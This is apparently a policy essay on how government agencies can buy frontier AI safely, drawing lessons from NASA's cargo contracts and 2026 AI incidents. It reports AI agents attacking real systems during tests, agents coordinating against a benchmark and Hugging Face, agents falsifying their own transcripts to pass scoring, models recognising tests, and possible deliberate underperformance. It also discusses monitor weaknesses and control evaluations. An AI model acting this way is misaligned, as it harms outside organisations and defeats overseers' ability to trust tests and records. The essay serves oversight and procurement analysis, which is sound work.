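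Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. The lower attack rate is good news for a buyer if it came from training, but if it came from awareness, unsafe models have become more likely to pass. The attack rate alone fits both explanations. Testers could look only at runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

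### Tests that cause harm

UK AISI left internet access on and switched off some safety filters to see the most that the models could do. Its *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of the exercise across several models. In 10 of them, an agent (a model that takes a series of actions on its own) acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 separate unsanctioned actions during the runs, by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

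AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so it had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Impossible tasks also led to a much larger incident at OpenAI that month. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark with mistakes that made some tasks unsolvable. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, later sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and sent more than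 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models.

The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark scored them. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to make a false solution pass. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it anyway, partly to help the other agents. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

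The most worrying finding for a buyer is that some agents falsified their test records. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had solved each task, and at least 20% of those METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. Applying Bayes' rule to a test result assumes that the record is accurate, and an unsafe model that can alter the record is more likely to pass.

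METR's three researchers had six days on site for their investigation. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The researchers could not question the main model involved. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their scope did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

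A NASA demonstration flight could also have hurt someone, so each company needed an FAA launch licence and had to follow the station's safety rules. A developer needs no such licence to run a dangerous evaluation. UK AISI now argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This is sensible, but a sealed environment is less like the real world, so a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

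### Failures too rare for a test to find

Even an honest model in a realistic test can have faults too rare to show up. By the 3/n rule for clean flight records, an agency needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

Such a rate would be negligible for a cargo capsule that flies a few times a year, but not for a popular AI model. If the 1.3 million people who have adopted the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal each sent it ten requests a day, it would receive 13 million requests daily.

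| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Expected failures in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 130 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 1.3 |

Most of the failures might be trivial, such as garbled sentences. But 130 a day is far too many if they are leaked files or false entries in intelligence summaries.

A computer can run 300,000 short questions quickly, but someone has to judge the answers, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. Judging long agent tasks is much more expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to study about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, examining 300,000 agent runs would cost more than $90 million. Most runs would be shorter and simpler, so the real cost might be far lower, but few agencies could afford even a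 tenth of that $90 million.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Adversaries break both assumptions. Suppose a model reveals a confidential record in response to one unusual request, which ordinary users make once in 10 million times. A random sample would almost certainly miss it. An attacker would look for that request and, after finding it, could share it with others and keep repeating it, so the model may fail on close to 100% of that attacker's attempts.

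Agents can break the independence assumption without a human attacker. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Testing each agent separately would not have predicted this, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. METR also judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

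Some failures are common under the right conditions. At AISI, Mythos 5 was given a task with no apparent solution and took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. At that rate, 13 runs would have a 95% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once. If the same model rarely misbehaves on tasks it can solve, a tester who used only those might need thousands of runs to see a problem. An agency buying an agent should therefore include some impossible tasks in its tests, inside an environment the agent cannot leave.

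### A judgement of low risk that depends on weak models

Developers also publish arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes. Anthropic lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

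ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to how Anthropic had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

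The review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

If a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, nobody needs to know whether it would have hidden its aims during a test. This argument from limited capability fails as soon as models become capable enough. METR has relied on it for some time, including in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

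The margin is shrinking and getting harder to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need to speed up AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An agency that relied on such a judgement would need a new one for every model it bought, including upgrades to a model it already had.

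A finding of limited capability also depends on tests, and a model could in principle do badly on them deliberately.

### Evidence from inside the model and the company

METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It had an AI system review the reasoning text GPT-5 wrote while working. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the test results were not misleading.

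Reasoning text can expose a plan that a model hides in its final answer. But a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour, and what it writes may be wrong, as Mythos 5's claims about simulated people were. Apollo Research has argued for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Such access may reveal that a model has recognised a test even if it never mentions one, but it cannot yet give a buyer a reliable reading of the model's aims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. It adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

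Evidence about how the developer trained and supervised the model can show why a good score might be misleading. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had let grading during training put pressure on its models' reasoning text, trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and left agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. The first mistake, which a buyer could not have discovered from behavioural test scores, matters especially to evaluators because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever looks good.

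NASA could accept design reviews in place of some flights because engineers understood how rockets fail. AI researchers know much less about how a particular training step produces a particular fault. An agency can still review the training process to learn where to look for faults, but because of this gap in knowledge, the review can't replace nearly as much testing.

Outsiders need the developer's permission to see most of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team in October, and it had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the review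 of automated research that METR published in November.

Even an auditor with close access must trust the company to some extent. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They say an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Access also helps only if somebody uses it, and NASA never exercised its right to some of Boeing's simulator data.

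### Incident reports and monitoring in use

Incident reports contain the failures that testers did not think to look for, but only if someone notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during evaluations. An outside partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

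Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

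When METR (2026) assessed Opus 4.6 in March, it was more confident that the risk was very low because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. Nobody then knew about the January break-in. The break-in happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct, but the case shows how long a serious incident can stay hidden in a developer's own records. A clean incident history is weak evidence unless the buyer knows how thoroughly someone searched for incidents.

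Monitoring can catch a failure while it is happening. Usually one frontier model reads another's actions and reasoning and raises an alarm. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's system took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The people receiving an alarm also need the authority to stop a model quickly.

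Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. He wants developers to protect those records as they would any critical security system, because a monitor is of little use if the model can alter the records it relies on. Misbehaviour may become harder to detect, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

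A monitor is much more likely to spot actions that look wrong, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server, than bad advice that reads like good advice. Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

### Widening access slowly

An agency can also let a small group use a model for low-stakes work before giving it to everyone. Apollo Research recommends starting with unclassified information and few permissions, and sending the model back to the laboratory if it does something worrying. NASA did much the same when it put modest cargo on Dragon's first visit to the station.

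A pilot provides far more trials than most agencies could pay for. If 300 people each send ten requests a day, they will send 300,000 in 100 working days. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests would appear about three times on average during the pilot, instead of 130 times a day across GenAI.mil. But the results can be used to bound the failure rate only if people would notice each failure, and the bound applies only to that version of the model and that kind of work.

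A pilot deployment cannot reveal failures that occur only under conditions it lacks. Attackers may ignore a model until it handles something worth stealing. An agent without access to payments cannot misuse them, and a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high will pass every low-stakes stage. Such a model passes about as often as a safe one, so by Bayes' rule, months of good behaviour would barely lower the estimated risk.

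For this reason, Apollo Research also recommends control evaluations, which measure whether an agency's safeguards would contain a misaligned model that earlier tests had missed. Testers can tell a model to cause harm inside a sealed copy of the agency's systems and count how often the monitors and permissions stop it. Because the testers have told the model to attack, they needn't worry that it is hiding its intentions, though it may still hold back some of its ability. The agency should repeat the exercise before each increase in access and with each more capable model, because a new model may get past safeguards that stopped an earlier one.

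## What leverage the government has over AI developers

An agency needs a developer's cooperation to rehearse attacks with a new model, inspect training records or learn about past incidents. SpaceX and Orbital accepted NASA's terms partly because they needed its money, but frontier AI developers need the government's money much less. Yet in June 2026 the US government held back the newest models of two developers without using a contract.

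### The government as a customer

SpaceX was small when NASA began paying it. Reader Supported News, drawing on internal company documents, reports that SpaceX lost about $4 million in 2002 and $14.5 million in 2003. NASA's first milestone payment in 2006, $23.1 million for a briefing, was larger than both losses combined. By the end of 2012, SpaceX had orders for more than 40 launches, worth about $4 billion, and NASA's initial order for cargo deliveries equaled about 40% of that amount. Orbital was older and had other customers, but NASA paid it about $910 million under COTS and CRS between February 2008 and September 2012, or nearly $200 million a year.

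The Defense Department's 2025 agreements capped payments to each of four AI developers at $200 million over the whole agreement. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in November 2026, about 250 times that cap.

| Supplier | Customer | Share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2023 | US government | 25.2% |
| SpaceX, 2025 | US government | 20.9% |
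| SpaceX, 2026 | NASA alone | About 5%, by Elon Musk's estimate |
| Anthropic, 2026 prospectus | Government agencies | Under 1% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Defense Department, if it spent the full $200m in one year | 0.4% |

24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026) reports the government's share of SpaceX's revenue from the company's own filing, and Finviz quotes the post in which Musk gave his estimate. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure, which may be lower than other developers' because President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models.

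These numbers limit what a government can demand in return for a contract. Suppose it will buy only from developers that let it review each new model, and the review delays the model's release by d days. If a developer has annual revenue R, and the delay costs it a share s of its revenue for those days, it loses s × R × d/365. A contract worth V stops being worth the wait when

s = 365 × V / (R × d).

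With V at $200 million and R at $50 billion, a 30-day delay cancels out the value of the contract if it costs OpenAI 4.9% of its revenue for those 30 days. A seven-day delay would have to cost 21% of a week's revenue to do the same. A new model that wins customers from rivals could easily be worth 5% of a month's revenue, but probably not 21% of a week's. A developer might therefore accept a short review to get a contract, but is unlikely to accept a long one, especially if every new model needs its own review.

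xAI is an exception because it now belongs to SpaceX, which earns a fifth of its revenue from the government. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the share would probably be higher without SpaceX's recent mergers. But the government also depends on SpaceX, which in 2025 flew 11 of its 12 medium and heavy national security launches and all five American cargo and crew missions to the space station. Semafor reports that SpaceX has warned investors that it might put its own plans for data centres in orbit ahead of new government work. A large share of revenue gives a customer less power when it has nowhere else to go.

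### What developers want besides revenue

Developers already cooperate with the government even when it isn't buying anything. The Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Some covered unreleased models, and developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so testers could look for dangerous abilities.

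Security is part of the attraction of working with the government, because intelligence agencies can help developers protect their models from foreign spies in ways no private firm could match. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI. Executive Order 14409 also directs agencies to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, which could bring developers many customers outside the government.

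The government's disapproval can also drive customers away. After the Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, the design company Figma told investors that it might find it harder to sell to government agencies because it had built its AI features on Anthropic's Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus warned of "material revenue losses" and harm to its reputation with customers, partners and investors (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Anthropic said in court that it could lose billions of dollars (MLex, *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*).

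Those losses would be many times larger than a $200 million contract, but Anthropic has kept growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the harm it faced when it asked the court for quick relief.

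Some private customers took Anthropic's side. When OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic lost favour, users boycotted OpenAI, which helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. A developer that depends on the public and on scarce researchers has to consider their reaction to a government contract as well as officials' reaction to a refusal.

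### Executive Order 14409

The order gives the government a way to examine models it is not buying, but only for their cyber abilities. Under its text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark and consults other officials before deciding. If the model is covered, the developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

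Trusted partners could receive a model long before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define trusted partners or limit how long they may have a model to themselves. A developer and the government could in principle agree never to release it more widely. Officials had reportedly planned a 90-day period and shortened it to win over a sceptical industry.

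The order also leaves out what happens if the government finds something alarming. It disclaims any licensing requirement and invokes no law that would let agencies enforce one, so on paper the government can test a model but not block its release.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would use up part of an already short 30-day window.

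NASA's space station programme also wrote its own rules and judged whether capsules met them, so combining the two roles does not necessarily ruin a safety review. But SpaceX and Orbital could read the rules, and NASA's engineers had to defend them. An outside assessor would be more valuable under the AI order because so few people can see the standard.

### Two models held back

Within weeks of signing the order, the administration showed that it had stronger powers than the order describes.

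| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for all customers |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return after 19 days |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
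| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes its voluntary framework and declines to publish it |

Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The government did not have to sue Anthropic, pass a law or be an important customer to stop Americans from using a commercial product.

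OpenAI's case was milder. The company said it had shown officials its plans during its continuing work with the government and had agreed to start with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and took the government's request as a threat. The timing fits, but OpenAI had other reasons to stay on good terms with officials, including its classified work. Either way, it accepted a 12-day delay that no published contract required.

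Export controls are a crude way to hold back an AI model. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, every customer using the two models lost them without warning, whereas NASA's refusal to let a Dragon approach the station in March 2013 delayed one capsule by a day. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) observes that universities, health systems and banks learned that a government decision could cut off an important supplier, with no published criteria and no stated way to have it restored.

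### Rules that a company can read

NASA set out SpaceX's milestones and criteria in an agreement that is now public (NASA, 2006). NASA also let companies argue over the space station's published safety rules.

AI developers may have had some of the same chance to negotiate, since the order told agencies to design the framework with them. But universities, smaller companies and the public had no such chance, and they cannot read the result. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies when he discussed the programme in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). About 100 organisations had early access to models by then, and De Mooy found no published criteria for choosing them.

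The government has a good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed list of the benchmark's hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and might give attackers ideas. De Mooy accepts this and points to a precedent. For decades, the government has kept its assessment methods classified but published the encryption key length or computer speed at which export controls apply, so a developer could tell whether it needed permission.

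She wants the AI framework to publish which capabilities trigger a review, limit the review's length, and release the model automatically when time runs out. To hold it longer, officials would have to cite the law that allows it and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority.

The automatic release would stop officials from delaying a model by doing nothing. It would also put the burden of proof on the reviewers. A reviewer who had found worrying signs but no proof by the thirtieth day would have to allow the release or quickly find another legal power to block it. That may be the right balance when the government is restricting a private company's sales, but it would be wrong for an agency deciding whether to put a model on its own classified network, since the agency can decline to use it.

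A published threshold would be harder to write for AI than for encryption. Earlier federal policy set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, and the European Union uses 10^25. Developers know how much compute they will use before they begin training, but the amount is a poor measure of danger, since a little further training can give a model new abilities without putting it over the threshold. De Mooy would use such a threshold only to decide which models to examine.

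### What the buyer wants

NASA was protecting its own station and crew. A Dragon collision would have hurt NASA as much as anyone, so the office that controlled access to the station had strong reason to be careful. A government buyer of frontier AI may have quite different priorities.

In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out an AI strategy that puts speed first (Department of War, 2026). In it, he argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The other primary criterion is a benchmark for objectivity, which officials had 90 days to write, and he set no similar criterion for safety.

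He grouped testing and certification with contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in a statute. Managers would report each month on how quickly they were deploying AI. A system's future funding would depend mainly on how much people used it and what it did for their missions.

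The department's own procedures are much slower than this. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the military services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. At that pace, a model would reach users at least two months late. The board could waive some steps, but Courtney notes that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He proposes a standing certification system in which the services could accept one another's evidence.

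By contrast, Congress used its defence act for 2026 to require the department to set up a team by June to write standards for the performance and testing of AI models, and to adopt a policy on threats such as tampering and malicious instructions. The board cannot waive these requirements. In his memorandum of 5 June, the president also said that national security systems should be reliable and controllable.

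Evaluators can test a model within 30 days if they start before its release. Under Executive Order 14409, the government may already have had a covered model for 30 days when it is released. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its testers could share what they learn with colleagues who buy models. However, the NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, while an analyst choosing a model to summarise intelligence would need to know how often it invents facts.

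There are serious reasons for speed. Soldiers may die if an enemy has better tools, and a six-month-old model may be less reliable than its replacement. NASA accepted risks for similar reasons when it signed the CRS contracts early, but it kept separate officials whose job was to protect the station regardless of the delivery schedule. An AI purchase needs the same separation, but in January the department was instead giving its managers power to remove obstacles.

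Having several suppliers can make this worse. NASA used two cargo companies so that it could do without one if it failed. A buyer that dislikes safeguards can use competition to find the supplier with the fewest. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff he hoped its models would be good enough for the government to tolerate its safeguards. He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to promise officials whatever they wanted.

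### The dispute with Anthropic

In his memorandum, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This conflicted with Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

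Anthropic called the designation legally unsound and a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. Hegseth had implied that the designation would also stop military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. That would have affected far more of the company's revenue than the loss of its own government contracts.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable, because a commander who relies on a model cannot have its developer change it or switch it off during an operation. However, Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran after the designation.

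The department could consistently distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it, but needing a replacement limited what it could do. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models and said it would never again rely on a single provider. For at least the first few months, the department depended more on the developer, which earned under 1% of its revenue from government, than the developer depended on the department.

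The department had made two designations under different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument about security. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

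The ruling complicates efforts to make AI safer through government purchasing. To repair a fault, update a filter or withdraw a dangerous version, a developer must be able to influence its model. If an agency treats that ability as a threat, it may end up with a model that nobody can quickly correct. A contract could address both concerns by letting the developer propose changes and the agency decide when to install them, much as NASA had to approve Dragon's second approach after SpaceX changed its software.

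The dispute may also discourage developers from negotiating. When Rocketplane Kistler fell out with NASA, it lost one agreement and could still complain to GAO. An AI developer that objects to a term now has to consider that the government might exclude it from all federal business. A staged contract depends on both sides arguing openly about the criteria before they sign, which is harder when the government can punish a developer for disagreeing.

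### Making contracts depend on safety

In a letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making federal contracts conditional on a safety evaluation and approval. The requirement would apply to any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or earned at least $500 million from AI. The evaluation would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as hacking, and might later cover deception and an AI's ability to copy itself.

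Developers may not need government contracts enough to accept the condition. The letter's other requests partly address this problem. One is for Trump to use the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the most dangerous abilities, and another is for Congress to create an office in the Commerce Department that could impose fines. The president could impose the contract condition at once, as a first step.

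Another objection is that officials could use the approval to punish a company they dislike. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that reviewers step aside if their part of government is in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer. This rule could exclude NSA reviewers from assessing Anthropic, because the NSA's parent department is fighting the company in court. The Commerce Department's testers might also have had to withdraw in June, if the department's export controls counted as enforcement. The rule is sensible, but it would work only if some qualified reviewer remained, which is another reason to involve outside assessors.

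Brundage and colleagues want independent audits to be a condition of public purchases. They also suggest that government contracts require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer would then have its own money at stake, and so a reason to ask questions that a hurried agency might skip.

Purchasing power is better suited to requiring audits than to enforcing a pre-release review. An audit of how a company trains, tests and secures its models can take place between releases, so it need not delay them. The developer would have to pay the auditor, give up staff time and risk revealing secrets, but a $200 million contract could justify that even for OpenAI. An audit would also fit more easily with the Pentagon's 30-day demand, since much of the evidence would exist before a new model arrived.

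The audit would still have to be independent. Developers often pay for assessments of their own models, and Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop them from seeking out a lenient auditor. A government that makes the audit a condition of purchase could choose and pay the auditor itself.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, argues that contracts are a poor place to make rules for military AI. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without public debate. For example, three days after OpenAI's original deal, Altman responded to a public backlash by posting new wording for its surveillance limits on social media. The new wording prohibits using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, which might still allow surveillance that results incidentally from another task.

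Developers also have weak means of enforcing their contract terms against the government. In an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and claim money later. Other transaction agreements don't include that procedure unless the two sides write one in. If a developer's model reaches the military through another company's platform, the developer's rights may depend on a separate contract with that company. Cancelling the contract comes too late to prevent the use the developer objected to.

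Tillipman's argument is convincing for rules about what the government may do to other people, because a citizen under surveillance is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it. The argument is weaker against acceptance tests, because an agency that pays for an accurate assistant is protecting itself and can refuse to pay or stop using the product. NASA's contracts similarly protected its own space station, while the FAA protected the public under a law.

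### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Anthropic may have been justified. The think tank objects to a president stopping models in secret and without clear authority from Congress. A president acting this way could, for instance, approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. The think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and congressional override.

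The two cases show that the government can stop a release and that a developer may wait for its consent. This is slightly too little evidence to call the present system a licensing regime, because developers have no known legal duty to ask before releasing a model, and other frontier models may not need approval. The practical effect on a company deciding when to launch may still be much the same as under licensing.

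The administration defends its voluntary system as a way to protect the country without stifling an industry it wants to lead the world. The White House says it is working "hand-in-hand" with companies, and the order blames the previous administration for burdening them with bureaucracy. Voluntary testing can proceed without a law requiring it, which Congress has not passed, and a developer that wants to help will probably reveal more than one that is meeting a legal minimum. The Commerce Department's 40 or more assessments are evidence that developers will hand over sensitive models without being ordered to.

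According to Just Security, leading developers also have self-interested reasons to cooperate. They can help write the rules, gain respectability from the government's approval, and become trusted partners while smaller competitors do not. A developer could sincerely want the safety review and still enjoy these benefits.

The Congressional Research Service identifies weaknesses that remain even if everyone acts in good faith. An important developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. A voluntary system can't stop a developer from declining. After June 2026 a developer might be afraid to refuse, but then its participation is hardly voluntary, and the order's promise not to require a licence gives it little protection.

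## A staged AI contract worked through

The contract in this section is hypothetical, and its sums, deadlines and limits are assumed round numbers. An agency wants an assistant that can search its records, draft replies and write software. It has up to $200 million to spend and signs with two developers of frontier models for up to $100 million each. Each developer's assistant goes through the same five stages. If both pass, the agency keeps both so that it can continue working if it has to switch one off.

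### Five stages

| Stage | Evidence required | Judge | Payment to the two suppliers together | What a pass opens | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents and security plan (2 months) | List of every part of the version on offer, safety case, past incidents, security plan | The agency's security office | $4m | A sealed test network with invented data | Anything is still missing after 30 extra days |
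| 2. Isolated testing (2 months) | Acceptance tests on unseen questions, and simulated sabotage against the agency's safeguards | Federally funded research centre | $10m | Copies of real but non-sensitive records | The supplier fails twice, or the model gets out of the test network |
| 3. Independent audit (4 months) | Repeats of the supplier's own tests, staff interviews, training and incident records | Outside auditor | $16m | Live records for 300 pilot staff per supplier, for reversible tasks | The supplier refuses promised access, or leaves a serious finding unfixed for 60 days |
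| 4. Limited pilot (5 months) | 100 working days with errors below the agreed limits and no serious incident | Research centre | $20m for running it, $30m on success | All staff, for the tasks in the pilot | A serious incident has no explanation after 60 days, or a second one occurs |
| 5. Wider use (2 years) | Quarterly samples of work and a yearly audit | Research centre and auditor | $120m in eight equal payments | New tasks, each after its own test | A serious incident occurs, or the supplier makes an untested change |

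The judge at each stage reports whether the evidence meets the criteria. A named agency official then decides whether to open the next level of access. The official may refuse access after a favourable report but may not grant it after an unfavourable one, which keeps the burden of proof on the supplier.

A task is reversible if the agency can easily undo it. A clerk can throw away a bad draft, and a programmer can reject a faulty change to software. During the pilot, the assistant may not pay a claim, delete a file or send a message outside the agency. The pilot also excludes the most sensitive files, because reading them could lead to a leak that nobody can undo.

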